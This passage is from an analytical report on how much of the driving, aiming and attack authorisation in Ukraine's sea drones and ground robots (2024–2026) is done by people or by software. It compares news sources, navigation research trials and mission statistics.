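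In late July 2026 Group 13 attacked two pieces of radar equipment in Crimea with FPV drones from its newest Maguras. *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea* (Levytska, 2026) identifies them as the command vehicle of a Podlyot radar and a Parol-4 interrogator, which helps air defences recognise friendly aircraft. Thirteen said his boats now threatened Russian forces on land too.

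People very probably flew these drones. A year earlier, in 2025, Xena and a military intelligence spokesman told Varenikova that operators guide the small quadcopters that the Maguras launch. But engineers could have added a target lock since then.

Adding one would have a practical purpose, because the pilot could lose the picture just before impact. By the rule of thumb for radio range given earlier, a boat 20 km from the target with an antenna a metre above the water would lose direct contact with a drone that dropped below about 15 m. This would be less of a problem for a boat closer to shore or one that used an aircraft as a relay. Levytska does not report how far out the boats were or how the pilots stayed in contact.

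### The Sargan's machine gun

The navy's boats were probably firing machine guns in combat by April 2026. A video of the attack on the Russian-held Sivash drilling rig shows gunfire from the water, and a Ukrainian military blogger thought it came from Sargan-3000s, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unleashes machine gun-toting drones into the Black Sea* (2026).

Accounts differ on how the duel announced on 12 September began. According to NV's *Ukraine’s Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle* (2026), military intelligence identified the Russian boat and the Sargan then joined the fight. According to Ozberk's *The first USV duel* (2026), the Sargan itself detected the boat. Both link to the same post by the navy, so the difference probably comes from paraphrasing. Both accounts could be true if a military intelligence report sent the Sargan to the area,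 where its camera then picked up the boat. NV's version is more specific about who was involved, and the navy did credit military intelligence with a part in the operation.

Sources also describe the turret differently. NV calls it "automated", while Nowakowsky (2026), in *'First-ever battle'*, calls it a remote weapons station with a 12.7 mm gun. The second description is better, because the "RWS" in the turret's name, Protector RWS, stands for "remote weapons station". Vivdych published a picture from the October fight with a Shahed, taken by the turret camera that the gunner uses to aim.

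Such turrets automate part of the aiming by stabilising the gun. One degree of roll moves the aim by almost 9 m at 500 m, so a gun without stabilisation would mostly miss. Many remote turrets also have a target lock, but it is unknown whether the Sargan's crew used one in September.

The navy's second win over a Russian boat came at night in November. According to 24 Канал, aimed fire stopped the Russian boat during a chase, and "operators" then destroyed it. The article also calls the turret automatic, but since it credits operators with destroying the boat, the word probably means no more there than it does in NV.

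### Which decisions are known

| Engagement | Who set the route? | Who chose the target? | Who authorised the attack? | Who steered or aimed at the end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mi-8 helicopters, December 2024 | unknown | probably an operator | unknown | operator or tracker before launch, then the missile's seeker |
| Su-30 fighters, May 2025 | people planned the ambush | people chose the type of target; unknown for each jet | unknown | unknown before launch, then the missile's seeker |
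| Radar equipment, July 2026 | unknown | probably people, from intelligence | unknown | probably FPV pilots |
| Russian sea drone, September 2026 | unknown | military intelligence, according to NV | unknown | probably a remote gunner |

Nobody has named the person who authorised any of these attacks. A commander could have approved the radar equipment as a target before the boats left. An operator has little time to ask a superior about a jet that crosses the missile's range in 40 seconds. Group 13 probably had advance permission to shoot at any Russian military aircraft in the area, and the operator then decided whether a particular one qualified. This would be normal for air defence, but it gives the operator more responsibility than a pilot has when attacking a ship that planners picked days before.

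It is also largely unclear how these boats navigate their routes. Group 13 normally uses an autopilot for most of a mission, and there is no obvious reason for a missile boat to travel differently. The navy has said less about the Sargan.

### What the SBU said about the Sea Baby

In October 2025, the SBU claimed capabilities beyond any seen in the recorded engagements. Its press service listed target recognition and automatic capture for the machine-gun version, according to Ukrainian News' *SSU shows new generation of Sea Baby maritime drones*. SBU general Lukashevych also claimed AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting for the new boats.

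Automatic capture usually means locking onto a target. Recognition means labelling the object, for example as a boat or a helicopter, and friend-or-foe identification means working out whose side it is on. A system can lock onto a target without being able to recognise it or identify its side, and it can have all three functions without permission to fire.

Lukatsky and Gatopoulos covered a demonstration for the Associated Press. They describe a boat with a machine-gun turret, another with a multiple rocket launcher, and operators controlling the boats from a van. They rely on Lukashevych's word for the friend-or-foe identification software. He also said that the boats can launch small attack drones and destroy themselves to avoid capture. To show that the software works, the SBU would have needed to test it on friendly and hostile targets and report how often it was wrong, and no such results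 are public.

Friendly and enemy craft are hard to tell apart. A conventional interrogator such as the Parol-4 sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Software that works from camera images can confuse the two sides, because both fly the Mi-8 and small grey boats look much alike. Such software might still be useful as a warning, for instance when a gunner is about to fire at another Sea Baby.

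It is unclear whether a person must still fire the weapon. The press-service statement, as Ukrainian News reports it, lists the functions but does not mention the trigger. The term "AI-assisted" and the presence of operators in the van suggest that a person still makes the decision. One operator told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos that the crew's cohesion was probably the most important thing. The SBU did not advertise a boat that fights without a connection, which would have changed my reading. Still, the turret could have an autonomous firing mode that a demonstration with operators present would not reveal.

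The rocket version carries ten tubes for 122 mm Grad rockets, which are normally unguided, so neither a person nor software can correct their course after launch. Lukashevych said the rockets let the SBU attack from outside the range of enemy fire. But unguided rockets are hard to aim from a rolling boat, and a stray one could do more harm than a homing missile.

### The boats at Sochi and Benghazi

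The attack on the *Nefrit* in Sochi on 3 September 2026 was a one-way mission using boats other than the Magura and Sea Baby. *Ukraine Attacked Russian Ship in Port of Sochi* (Safronov, 2026) relays a report in The Times, whose defence-industry sources said that the navy's boats were K3 Scouts from the British firm Kraken Technology. A K3 is about 8.5 m long, carries up to 600 kg and can reach 102 km/h. Its stated range of 1,200 km would get it from Odesa to Sochi but not back.

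The American company AV, formerly AeroVironment, developed the K3's navigation system, according to Euromaidan Press. That information concerns the journey, but there is no public account of who or what steered the two boats inside the port. Thirteen's comments about Magura pilots are weak evidence here because both the boat and the service were different.

Seven sea drones attacked the Russian corvette *Merkury* and the cargo ship *Angara* at Benghazi, Libya, on 22 November. President Zelenskyy said the boats were Ukrainian-made (Höller, 2026, *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port*), but their type is not public. The SBU says a mothership carried them to the launch area (UNITED24 Media, *Beyond the Black Sea*). Libyan officials said that defenders intercepted at least four boats and that two hit the corvette. Satellite images show the corvette capsized and mostly under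 water.

The mothership brought the boats most of the way, so they needed much less navigation than on a Black Sea crossing. British forces have also tested shortening the trip by parachuting a K3 from a transport aircraft.

The released video shows several boats running into the side of the moored *Merkury*. They could have used stored coordinates to reach the berth and a target lock to steer the last stretch. Remote pilots more likely steered the boats, because they had to reach two particular ships in a foreign port while defenders tried to stop them. The pilots would have needed a communications link off the Libyan coast. The mothership could have relayed their signals if it stayed nearby, but its crew would have had good reason to leave before the first explosion.

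## How ground robots are driven, and what the supply missions show

People still drive most ground robots by video because travel is so difficult to automate on land. On a dirt track, an error of one metre can put a robot in a ditch. Travel was the easy part to automate for sea drones, because a boat has little to hit in the middle of the Black Sea. Its autopilot needs a position and a heading, and an error of a hundred metres rarely matters until the boat nears its target.

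Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI Committee, said in the Milwaukee Independent that navigation for ground robots and sea drones has "far more nuances than with aerial drones". Sea drones mostly run into difficulty near the coast, while ground robots can have trouble wherever there is a crater.

### What a low camera misses

Holes are especially hard to see from a robot. If a camera is 1 m above flat ground and a trench 1 m wide lies 10 m ahead, the near edge hides all but the top 10 cm of the far wall. (In general, a camera at height *h* sees to a depth of *hw*/*d* in a hole of width *w* at distance *d*.) On the operator's screen, the trench is a thin dark strip that could just as well be a puddle, and at 6 km/h the robot reaches it in six seconds.

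An aerial drone can see straight down to the ground. Kyiv Post, which visited the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot unit in November 2025, reports that a drone always scouts the route ahead of an evacuation robot.

Tall grass causes the opposite problem, because it can look solid to a laser even where a robot could push through. Mud may look firm. During Kyiv Post's visit, a tracked robot got stuck on a muddy road beside a wood, and its operators couldn't tell from the video what had caught it. They freed it by spinning the tracks. Wire can tangle in the wheels, and a camera can't see a buried mine. Shelling changes the ground, so a route that was clear on one trip may have a crater on the next.

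Operators therefore have to read the terrain as well as steer. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) says training operators is harder than it looks, because driving a ground robot requires different judgement from flying a drone.

Better hardware helps with some obstacles. According to Kuzio, tracks suit rough ground and wheels are faster on good ground. Kuzio also describes robots that retrieve disabled robots. In October 2026 an amphibious robot carried ammunition and food over 40 km across rivers, canals and marshland (The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine carries out first logistics mission using an amphibious UGV*).

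### The links, and how each one fails

Slow speed makes ground robots easier to drive remotely. If video and commands together take half a second, a robot at 6 km/h moves about 80 cm in that time, while a Magura V5 at full speed moves 11 m. However, maintaining a video feed from a ground robot is harder because it sits low, where hills and trees can block the signal.

A direct radio link is the simplest way to drive a ground robot. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, lists jamming, bad weather and terrain as things that can interrupt it. A single ridge or wood can cut the signal at a much shorter distance than it would travel over open water.

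A mesh network of drones, robots and ground stations can get around such obstacles. It also gives the signal several possible paths, so jamming one need not cut off the robot. Ryan O'Leary, a former commander of the volunteer unit Chosen Company, told Asia Times that a mesh is "essentially a prerequisite" for using ground robots at scale. However, each relay has to resend the video, so if all the radios share a channel, three hops take about three times as much airtime as one.

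An airborne relay needs fewer hops. By the rule of thumb for radio range, an aircraft at 100 m could reach a robot about 45 km away if nothing blocks the view. But the aircraft has to stay up for the whole trip. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said his unit's Termit robot made 18 supply runs in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per run. Small quadcopters can't fly that long, so a crew would have to keep replacing the relay or use a larger aircraft.

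A Starlink terminal lets a crew drive a robot from any distance, and robots move too slowly for the Starshield speed limits to affect their own terminals. But the terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so driving under trees to hide from Russian drones can block the link. The Lowy Institute reports that crews still need radio backups and airborne relays alongside Starlink.

Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but its length limits how far the robot can go, and RAND notes that blasts, shrapnel or rough ground can sever it. Unlike a robot that blows up at its destination, a supply robot also has to come back, and it could run over the cable it laid on the way out.

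### Driving a route that is already mapped

Waypoint navigation, the standard method for boats, works less well on land. A straight line between two stored positions may run through woods, and satellite navigation is often unavailable. Kuzio writes that evacuation robots can't use GPS because Russia would jam it.

Retracing a known route solves much of this. In one version, called teach-and-repeat, someone first drives the robot along the route while it records its sensor data. On later trips, the robot compares its current sensor data with the recording and steers back towards the original track. Because someone has already driven the route, the crew knows it was passable, at least on the day of the recording.

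With a laser scanner, or lidar, this doesn't require GPS:

1. The scanner sends out laser pulses and times the reflections. A pulse that returns after 100 billionths of a second has hit something 15 m away.
2. Software combines millions of these distances into a three-dimensional map.
3. On the next trip, the robot scans its surroundings and searches for the position on the map where the new scan fits best.
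4. It compares that position with the planned track and corrects its steering.

The best-documented use of such a map at the front was a supply run in the Kharkiv region in October 2026. The Lava regiment, part of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, first sent a robot with a lidar to scan the route. A second robot then drove 93% of the 20 km by itself, and an operator controlled it for the other 1.4 km, according to 24 Канал. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) rounds the autonomous distance up to 19 km. The software came from the German company Apex.AI and the Ukrainian-Estonian firm Farsight Vision.

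The operator took over in front of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Radio Svoboda interview with the battalion commander, Andrii Kopach. Some later coverage left out the takeover. UNITED24 Media's late November report of a nearly 20 km trip "without human intervention" was probably about the same mission.

Automatic driving also helps when the link is working. Driving by hand demands long concentration, and a mistake can ruin the mission, according to 24 Канал. The Lava crew could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of steering, Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*.

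But another vehicle has to make the first trip, through the same danger and without a map. The map goes out of date as shells fall and plants grow. The scan is probably worthwhile for a route that a unit uses every night, but it often won't be for a single evacuation from an unfamiliar position.

A robot could do without a map by following another vehicle or a soldier at a set distance and copying its leader's path. This is common in trials of military trucks, but neither the Lava mission nor the other well-documented automatic supply run, by the Achilles brigade, worked that way. Kyiv Post describes robots with jammers that escort evacuation robots, but does not say that either follows the other automatically.

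### Avoiding obstacles and losing the signal

The Achilles brigade used AI KIT, a navigation module made by Tencore, on its supply run. According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), the brigade sent TerMIT robots fitted with the module on a 17-hour route in late August 2026. Off-road, the module looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. When an object is in the way, the module estimates its size and nature without having to identify it exactly, then applies preset rules to decide whether to proceed. At night it uses a thermal camera.

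Militarnyi doesn't give the distance the robots travelled. At a steady 6 km/h they would have covered about 100 km in 17 hours, so they probably spent much of the time waiting or moving very slowly. The module also works while a robot is parked.

Tencore calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that in November the company had said only "maybe" and had not named the unit. The Lava mission, about two months later, was also billed as a world first. The number of times an operator stepped in would be a more useful measure of how well the robots drive, but Militarnyi doesn't report it for the August run.

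Tencore's statements about lost signals are hard to reconcile. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), published on 11 November, chief executive Maksym Vasylichenko said that a robot can keep going after losing both its signal and its position data, and called this the main function users rely on. Three weeks later, the company told Militarnyi that it was still working on letting robots continue without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions customers had asked for required this.

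Perhaps the current version can follow preset instructions through a short gap in the link, while driving for hours without one is still in development. The December statement deserves more weight because it admits a limitation.

Vasylichenko also said that the kit had helped save more than 30% of one unit's robots, according to the regiment commander's statistics. The company had delivered only a little over 20 kits, so good or bad luck on a few trips could change that figure a lot. Crews may also have tried the new kit on easier routes.

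A robot that loses its signal could return instead of carrying on, and it would at least be crossing ground it had just driven. But the casualty or the soldiers waiting for supplies would still be at the other end, and the robot might lead a Russian drone back to its crew. Tencore's public statements emphasise continuing the mission and don't describe an automatic return in combat.

TerMIT robots can already unload their cargo automatically at the end of a route. Tencore says nobody has asked for them to do this when communications are down, which suggests that crews still expect to have a connection when the supplies arrive.

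### Off-road trials away from the front

Published trials give better data, because researchers report their failures. *PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled research robot with a lidar. Using software designed to retrace a taught route, the robot repeated a 1,277 m route five times, past buildings, through grass and woods and across a car park.

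The team compared two ways of planning around obstacles. An ordinary planner judges the ground by its shape, so tall grass looks like a wall. PIVOT starts with the same planner but, when it finds no way through, sends laser images of the blocked area to GPT-5, an AI model that can interpret images. The model rates the expected power use *p*, vibration *v* and wheel slip *r* from 0 to 1, and the software combines them into a difficulty score:

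τ = 0.37*p* + 0.34*v* + 0.29*r*

The weights reflect how well each kind of prediction matched measurements from earlier drives. If the score is low, the planner can try driving through the area. If it still finds no path, a person takes over.

PIVOT drove 97.0% of the route, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary planner, and takeovers per run fell from 11 to three. Most of the gain came in vegetation. On the grass section, the share driven automatically rose from 12.3% to 100%. The three takeovers with PIVOT were at a closed fence door, a fallen branch and a human dummy. But a run with PIVOT took 65 minutes instead of 45, an average of 1.2 km/h.

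PIVOT also depends on an internet connection to GPT-5. If a robot using PIVOT at the front lost that connection, it would have to rely on the ordinary planner, which got through barely an eighth of the grass section. An onboard model would solve this, but RAND points out that more onboard computing makes a robot more expensive and complex.

*When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a ground robot that can call on an aerial drone to compensate for its low camera. The robot's planner generates 128 possible movements for the next four seconds and scores each by multiplying together the probabilities that the patches of ground along it are clear. A movement across five patches, each with a 30% chance of being blocked, scores 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

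If the average score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software recalculates it twice, first assuming that the uncertain patches are almost certainly clear, then that they are almost certainly blocked. With a 5% chance of a blockage in each patch, the same movement would score about 0.77. An aerial picture could therefore make a large difference, so the robot requests one. If neither assumption improved the score, the drone would stay on the ground.

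In 180 simulated trips of 99–563 m, the robot reached its goal 98.9% of the time with the drone's help and 92.8% without it. The gap was wider on the longest route, where it succeeded in 60 of 60 trips with the drone and 48 of 60 without it. These rates make the robot look more reliable than it was, because a trip counted as a success even if the robot got stuck and had to be freed on the way. That happened an average of 1.5 times per trip with the drone and 2.4 times without it.

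In the field, the team used a large model-truck chassis and covered about 2 km in all. Without the drone, the robot needed ten manual interventions. With it, the robot made eight requests, two of which were lost to network problems. It received maps for the other six and was able to continue each time. Even without enemy jamming, radios interfered with each other, equipment overheated in the sun and grass clogged the computer's fans.

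*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports different weak points in a navigation system called TRAIL, which needed eight interventions on a long route. Five were due to wheels slipping on wet ground, which better tyres might have prevented. Two involved small trees in the sensors' blind spots, and one happened because the software smoothed out a pair of tight turns between trees.

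In *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (2025), Majhor and Bos simulated 30,000 drives. Their planner succeeded in 98% of them, compared with 65% for driving in a straight line. It failed 694 times (2.3%). At that rate, a supply route made up of 20 such drives would be free of failures only about 63% of the time.

The front is harder to drive across than any of these test areas. The field trials had grass, trees and slopes, but no fresh craters, barbed wire, mines or people shooting at the robot. Samineni and colleagues could use GPS to set the route, and someone was close enough to move a stuck vehicle by hand. Anyone doing that in the kill zone would face the danger the robot was supposed to remove. A front-line robot may also have to choose between the easiest ground and a route that hides it from drones, and none of these success rates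 measures that choice.

### More than 170,000 missions in ten months

The Ministry of Defence's monthly counts show how quickly Ukraine has expanded robot supply and evacuation. Укрінформ's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), a report from the state news agency, gives the monthly totals below, and the last column shows how much each total grew:

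| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Growth over the previous month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 7,511 | – |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
| June | 16,663 | 19% |
| July | 19,935 | 20% |
| August | 25,136 | 26% |
| September | 28,491 | 13% |
| October | 31,398 | 10% |

The total is 171,253. Units log the missions in DELTA, the military's battle-management system, and the defence-technology agency Brave1 verifies them. Because units earn points for verified missions, some of the growth may come from better record-keeping, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase, especially since orders for robots have also risen sharply.

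By July 2025, 22 military units had robots, according to Kuzio, and by autumn 2026 almost every brigade did. The ministry planned to send 15,000 robots to the front in 2025. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads Brave1's ground-robot department, told Asia Times that Ukraine would contract 25,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. That implies it contracted about 12,500 in 2025, fewer than planned, although brigades also buy robots directly.

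Ukraine raised its goals for 2026 during the year. In January, it planned to produce more than 20,000 robots. In April, President Zelenskyy ordered the military to field at least 50,000. Contracted robots may not all be delivered, so it is too early to say whether Ukraine will reach that number.

### How much of the supply robots carry

Small Wars Journal wrote in May that robots handle roughly 80% of Ukraine's front-line logistics and that the Defence Ministry wants 100%. The 80% is probably too high for the whole army. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports that a battalion commander gave the same figure in November for the Third Army Corps alone. The Lowy Institute's article gives 70% for the 3rd Assault Brigade, part of that corps. This brigade is among the best-financed and most experienced with robots, so others probably rely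 on them less.

The brigade's robot commander, "Shorokh", told Kyiv Post that his robots deliver ten tons to forward positions in a typical week and up to 370 tons across the brigade in a month. Ten tons a week is only about 43 tons a month, so most of the 370 tons presumably moves between points further back, where driving is less dangerous, unless the larger figure comes from an exceptional month.

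A medic in the brigade told Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80% of its wounded. This may be the most important figure, because using a vehicle with a human driver risks the driver's life as well as the patient's.

### How long a robot lasts

Loss rates vary widely between sectors. InternetUA reports that robots on active sectors usually survive only three or four missions, which means roughly 30% are lost on each trip. NC-13 claims a similar rate, with 75% of its robots completing their missions. The Lowy Institute reports that a Ukrainian officer described much worse conditions, in which robots fail to arrive four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain.

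The Termit that made 18 runs in a month must have worked somewhere safer, because at a loss rate of 30% per run it would have had about a 0.2% chance of surviving them all.

The national figures also imply that many missions are less dangerous than those on active sectors. If every robot lasted 3.5 missions, October's 31,398 missions would have used up about 9,000 robots. Zelenskyy's target works out at about 4,200 new robots a month. To sustain October's pace with that supply, the average robot would need to complete seven or eight missions.

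Crews accept that they may lose several robots before one brings back a wounded soldier. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that "it's better to lose four machines than one soldier." A robot that drives itself well would save equipment, but the soldier's safety depends more on one robot completing the rescue, with either a person or software driving.

### How much of the driving is automatic

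Mission counts can't show how much of the driving is autonomous, because DELTA's total would be the same if people drove every metre. More useful measures are the share of the distance that software drives, the number of times a person takes over per trip and the number of people each robot needs. There are no national figures for any of them.

The Lava robot had one reported takeover in 20 km, while PIVOT averaged one every 413 m. These rates are not a reliable comparison of the software. The regiment had scanned Lava's route, and the operator could adjust the robot's track or set its speed without driving it by hand. Those adjustments may not have counted as takeovers. The Lava figure also comes from a single trip that the regiment chose to publicise.

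Kopach estimates that AI can currently drive only 20–30% of a typical route on average because of difficult terrain and barriers, according to InternetUA. He has good reason to present the technology favourably, so this low estimate is better evidence than the 93%.

There is less information on crews. A firsthand Kyiv Post report describes a junior and a senior operator working on one robot, while another soldier mainly watched more than 25 video feeds from ground and aerial drones. Evacuating one soldier typically involves at least half a dozen parts of the brigade, including drone crews, medics and ambulances. The brigade would still need most of these people if the robot drove itself.

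Kopach wants one dispatcher to supervise several robots. If software drove 93% of every route, one person could in theory handle about 14 robots, as long as no two needed help at once. If it drove 25%, four operators could handle only about five robots. The software has to drive most of the route before it greatly reduces the number of operators needed, although it can make an operator's job easier well before then.

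RAND judged in April that ground robots were "mostly still remotely operated", and that still looks right in December. Tencore had delivered just over 20 AI KITs by November and had another 210 scheduled. All of these kits combined would equip less than 1% of the 25,000 robots that Shmyryov expected Ukraine to contract in half a year. Other companies also make navigation software, but even ten times as many kits would leave most robots without one.

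RAND described autonomy as mostly used for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, rather than for driving. That description is now out of date, because Lava and Achilles have both since used automatic driving on real supply runs. Lava now plans to test Ukrainian systems and eventually let one operator control a mixed group of supply and combat robots. That operator would have less time to watch each robot's camera, which is a greater concern when some of the robots are armed.

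## Ground robots in assaults and the automation of aiming

Ukrainians have announced the first assault without infantry four times. The National Guard's Khartiia Brigade did so in December 2024, the 3rd Assault Brigade in July 2025 and President Zelenskyy in April 2026. In November 2026, 24 Канал also called the attack by 28 robots near Lyman the first. These assaults were called "robotic" because no infantry took part in the fighting. In those described in enough detail to check, people drove the robots and decided when to attack.

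### Lyptsi, December 2024

Khartiia's spokesman told national television on 20 December that "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment" had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted that he didn't identify the positions or give the exact date of the attack.

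Officers from the operation later gave a much fuller account in Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The brigade commander gave them a week to organise it. They set routes, checkpoints and communication channels, rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. About 30 drones attacked for an hour or two. Some were ground robots with machine guns or explosives. Others were FPV drones, one of them with an assault rifle, and large copters that dropped munitions. A defence source told Breaking Defense that the ground robots included the Ratel-S, according to Defense.info's *Ukraine and Drone Warfare*.

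Each drone had its own pilot, and the units used no swarm technology. Just under 100 people took part, or about three for every attacking drone. Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished. The robots took over the most dangerous part of the assault, but the operation still needed roughly as many people as an infantry company.

All of this comes from the brigade, and Trench Art notes that no footage of the attack is public. The officers admitted that one robot got stuck in mud, and one of them said he hadn't expected any success, which makes the account more believable. The account does not support the subheading of Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine's advanced UGVs execute missions*, which credits assaults to "fully autonomous systems" and cites Lyptsi as an example.

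### A surrender in July 2025

On 9 July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region "without infantry and without casualties" (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). ITC.ua's *The war of the future* reports that infantry from neighbouring units had already tried twice to take the position and failed.

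The strike unit NC-13 hit Russian fortifications with FPV drones and with robots carrying anti-tank mines. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the surviving Russians wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw the sign through an aerial drone and used drones to guide two prisoners to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Infantry entered only afterward (Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*).

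The called-off attack is the best evidence of human control in any of the assaults, because someone must have held the robot back. Image-recognition software can read a handwritten sign, but it would have called off the attack only if its developers had prepared it for a surrender. The sign is visible in the brigade's video, so outsiders can check at least this part of the account.

### One robot at a crossroads

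The robot that held a position for 45 days was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid and armed with a heavy machine gun. NC-13 used it in place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads. It drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. It is unclear what guarded the crossroads at night.

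Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) has the best description of how the crew decided to fire. Aerial drones watched the area and reported movement. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps said that "once a threat was confirmed", the operator received a signal and fired the robot's machine gun from about 10 km away. The spokesperson didn't say who confirmed the threat. It may have been the operator or someone else watching the drones' video.

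The corps says the robot stopped every attempt to break through, but no outside source has confirmed this. Washington Technology dates the operation to summer 2025, while Jacoby's account dates it to the end of the year, possibly because the corps released its video in late December.

The daily withdrawal was probably unavoidable, since batteries and ammunition run out. Mezha.Media's *The military showed how the Ukrainian Droid ground drone* lists 420 rounds for a Droid with a heavy Browning machine gun. At a typical 500 rounds a minute, that is about 50 seconds of continuous fire.

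OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), a machine-written entry, claims that "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". But the military says in ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) that operators controlled the robot from a secure shelter. The military's version is far more likely, since the OECD entry itself lists remote piloting among the robot's capabilities.

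The confusion probably comes from the Droid's software, which can help with aiming. razomua.media describes a combination of manual aiming and AI guidance. Software may therefore have turned the gun at the crossroads while a person decided when to fire.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. It reports that a smaller Droid "detected" two Russian soldiers before machine-gun fire killed one and wounded the other. In this kind of report, "the robot detected" may mean only that an operator saw something on the screen. The article relies on DevDroid and names the unit that operated the robot.

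### The capture announced in April 2026

On 13 April 2026 Zelenskyy said that unmanned platforms alone had captured an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war", and that Russian troops had surrendered. Experts told The Moscow Times that the statement was mainly a PR move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

He did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* points to an assault by Khartiia with 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots, which The Wall Street Journal had covered. But the Journal reported no surrender, and Khartiia's spokesman told it that soldiers found Russian bodies when they entered the position. The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026) attributes the operation to the 3rd Assault Brigade instead.

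The Independent's version fits better. Zelenskyy described a surrender achieved without infantry or losses, which closely matches the brigade's July 2025 announcement, so he may have been presenting a nine-month-old operation as news. He could also have meant a more recent operation that the military had not disclosed. An army officer quoted in Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* says the military initially withheld information about a robotic assault for operational secrecy.

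| Operation | Who set the route? | Who chose the target? | Who authorised the attack? | Who steered or aimed at the end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | planners | planners assigned targets | brigade commander ordered the assault; unknown for each shot | one pilot per drone |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | unknown | people, after two failed infantry attacks | unknown, but someone called off the last strike | probably operators |
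| Crossroads, 45 days in 2025 | unknown | people watching drone video | operator, after someone confirmed the threat | operator, perhaps with aiming software |
| Capture announced in April 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

If the April capture was the July operation, the second row answers for both. Otherwise the announcement is almost worthless as evidence about control.

### One-way attack robots

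The operator of a one-way attack robot aims it by steering, as with an explosive sea drone. The main difference is speed. A robot moving at 6 km/h covers less than 2 metres a second, while a Magura sea drone at full speed covers 22. The robot's operator can therefore wait until the last moment to detonate it or call it off, as long as the link is working.

The explosive charges that ground robots carry vary widely in size. NC-13's four-wheeled "Hyenas" carry about 20 kg of explosives, according to a Reuters report reprinted by The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. In May 2026, Ukraine's 100th Brigade used three robots together, and one distracted the Russians while another delivered a 300 kg charge to their shelter, 24 Канал reports. ArmyInform's *Total sweep* (2026) reports that in January NC-13 drove explosives 20 km to a Russian squad,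 and infantry then occupied the area. At 6 km/h, the drive would have taken more than three hours.

During Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026, the 3rd Army Corps used robots with two Bullspike grenade launchers each. The robots fired at Russian positions and then detonated inside the shelters, according to Mukhina (2026), in *New Vivaldi tactic*. Each robot therefore attacked twice, and a person could have approved each attack separately.

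The assault by 28 robots followed in the same area. According to 24 Канал, 18 had twin AT4 anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The article describes remote control but doesn't give the number of operators. The first public evidence came from Russian channels, and an Israeli military commentator analysed their reports. According to those channels, FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air stopped the robots.

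The same article makes the boldest claim about autonomy in ground attacks. It describes a tactic called "Griffin", in which heavy copters drop robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines and the robots then "autonomously" advance to set targets. This could mean that software drives them to positions people chose in advance, or just that they travel without soldiers. The article names no mission in which this happened, and it later describes AI and jam-resistant links as still needed for such assaults.

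### The stages of an automated shot

An automated turret breaks a shot into five stages, and software can handle any number of them.

1. **Detection.** A camera, radar or microphone picks up something that might be a target. The object is often tiny in the picture. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 30-degree view, an FPV drone 30 cm wide is only about five pixels wide at 200 m. A more sensitive detector misses fewer drones but reacts to more birds.
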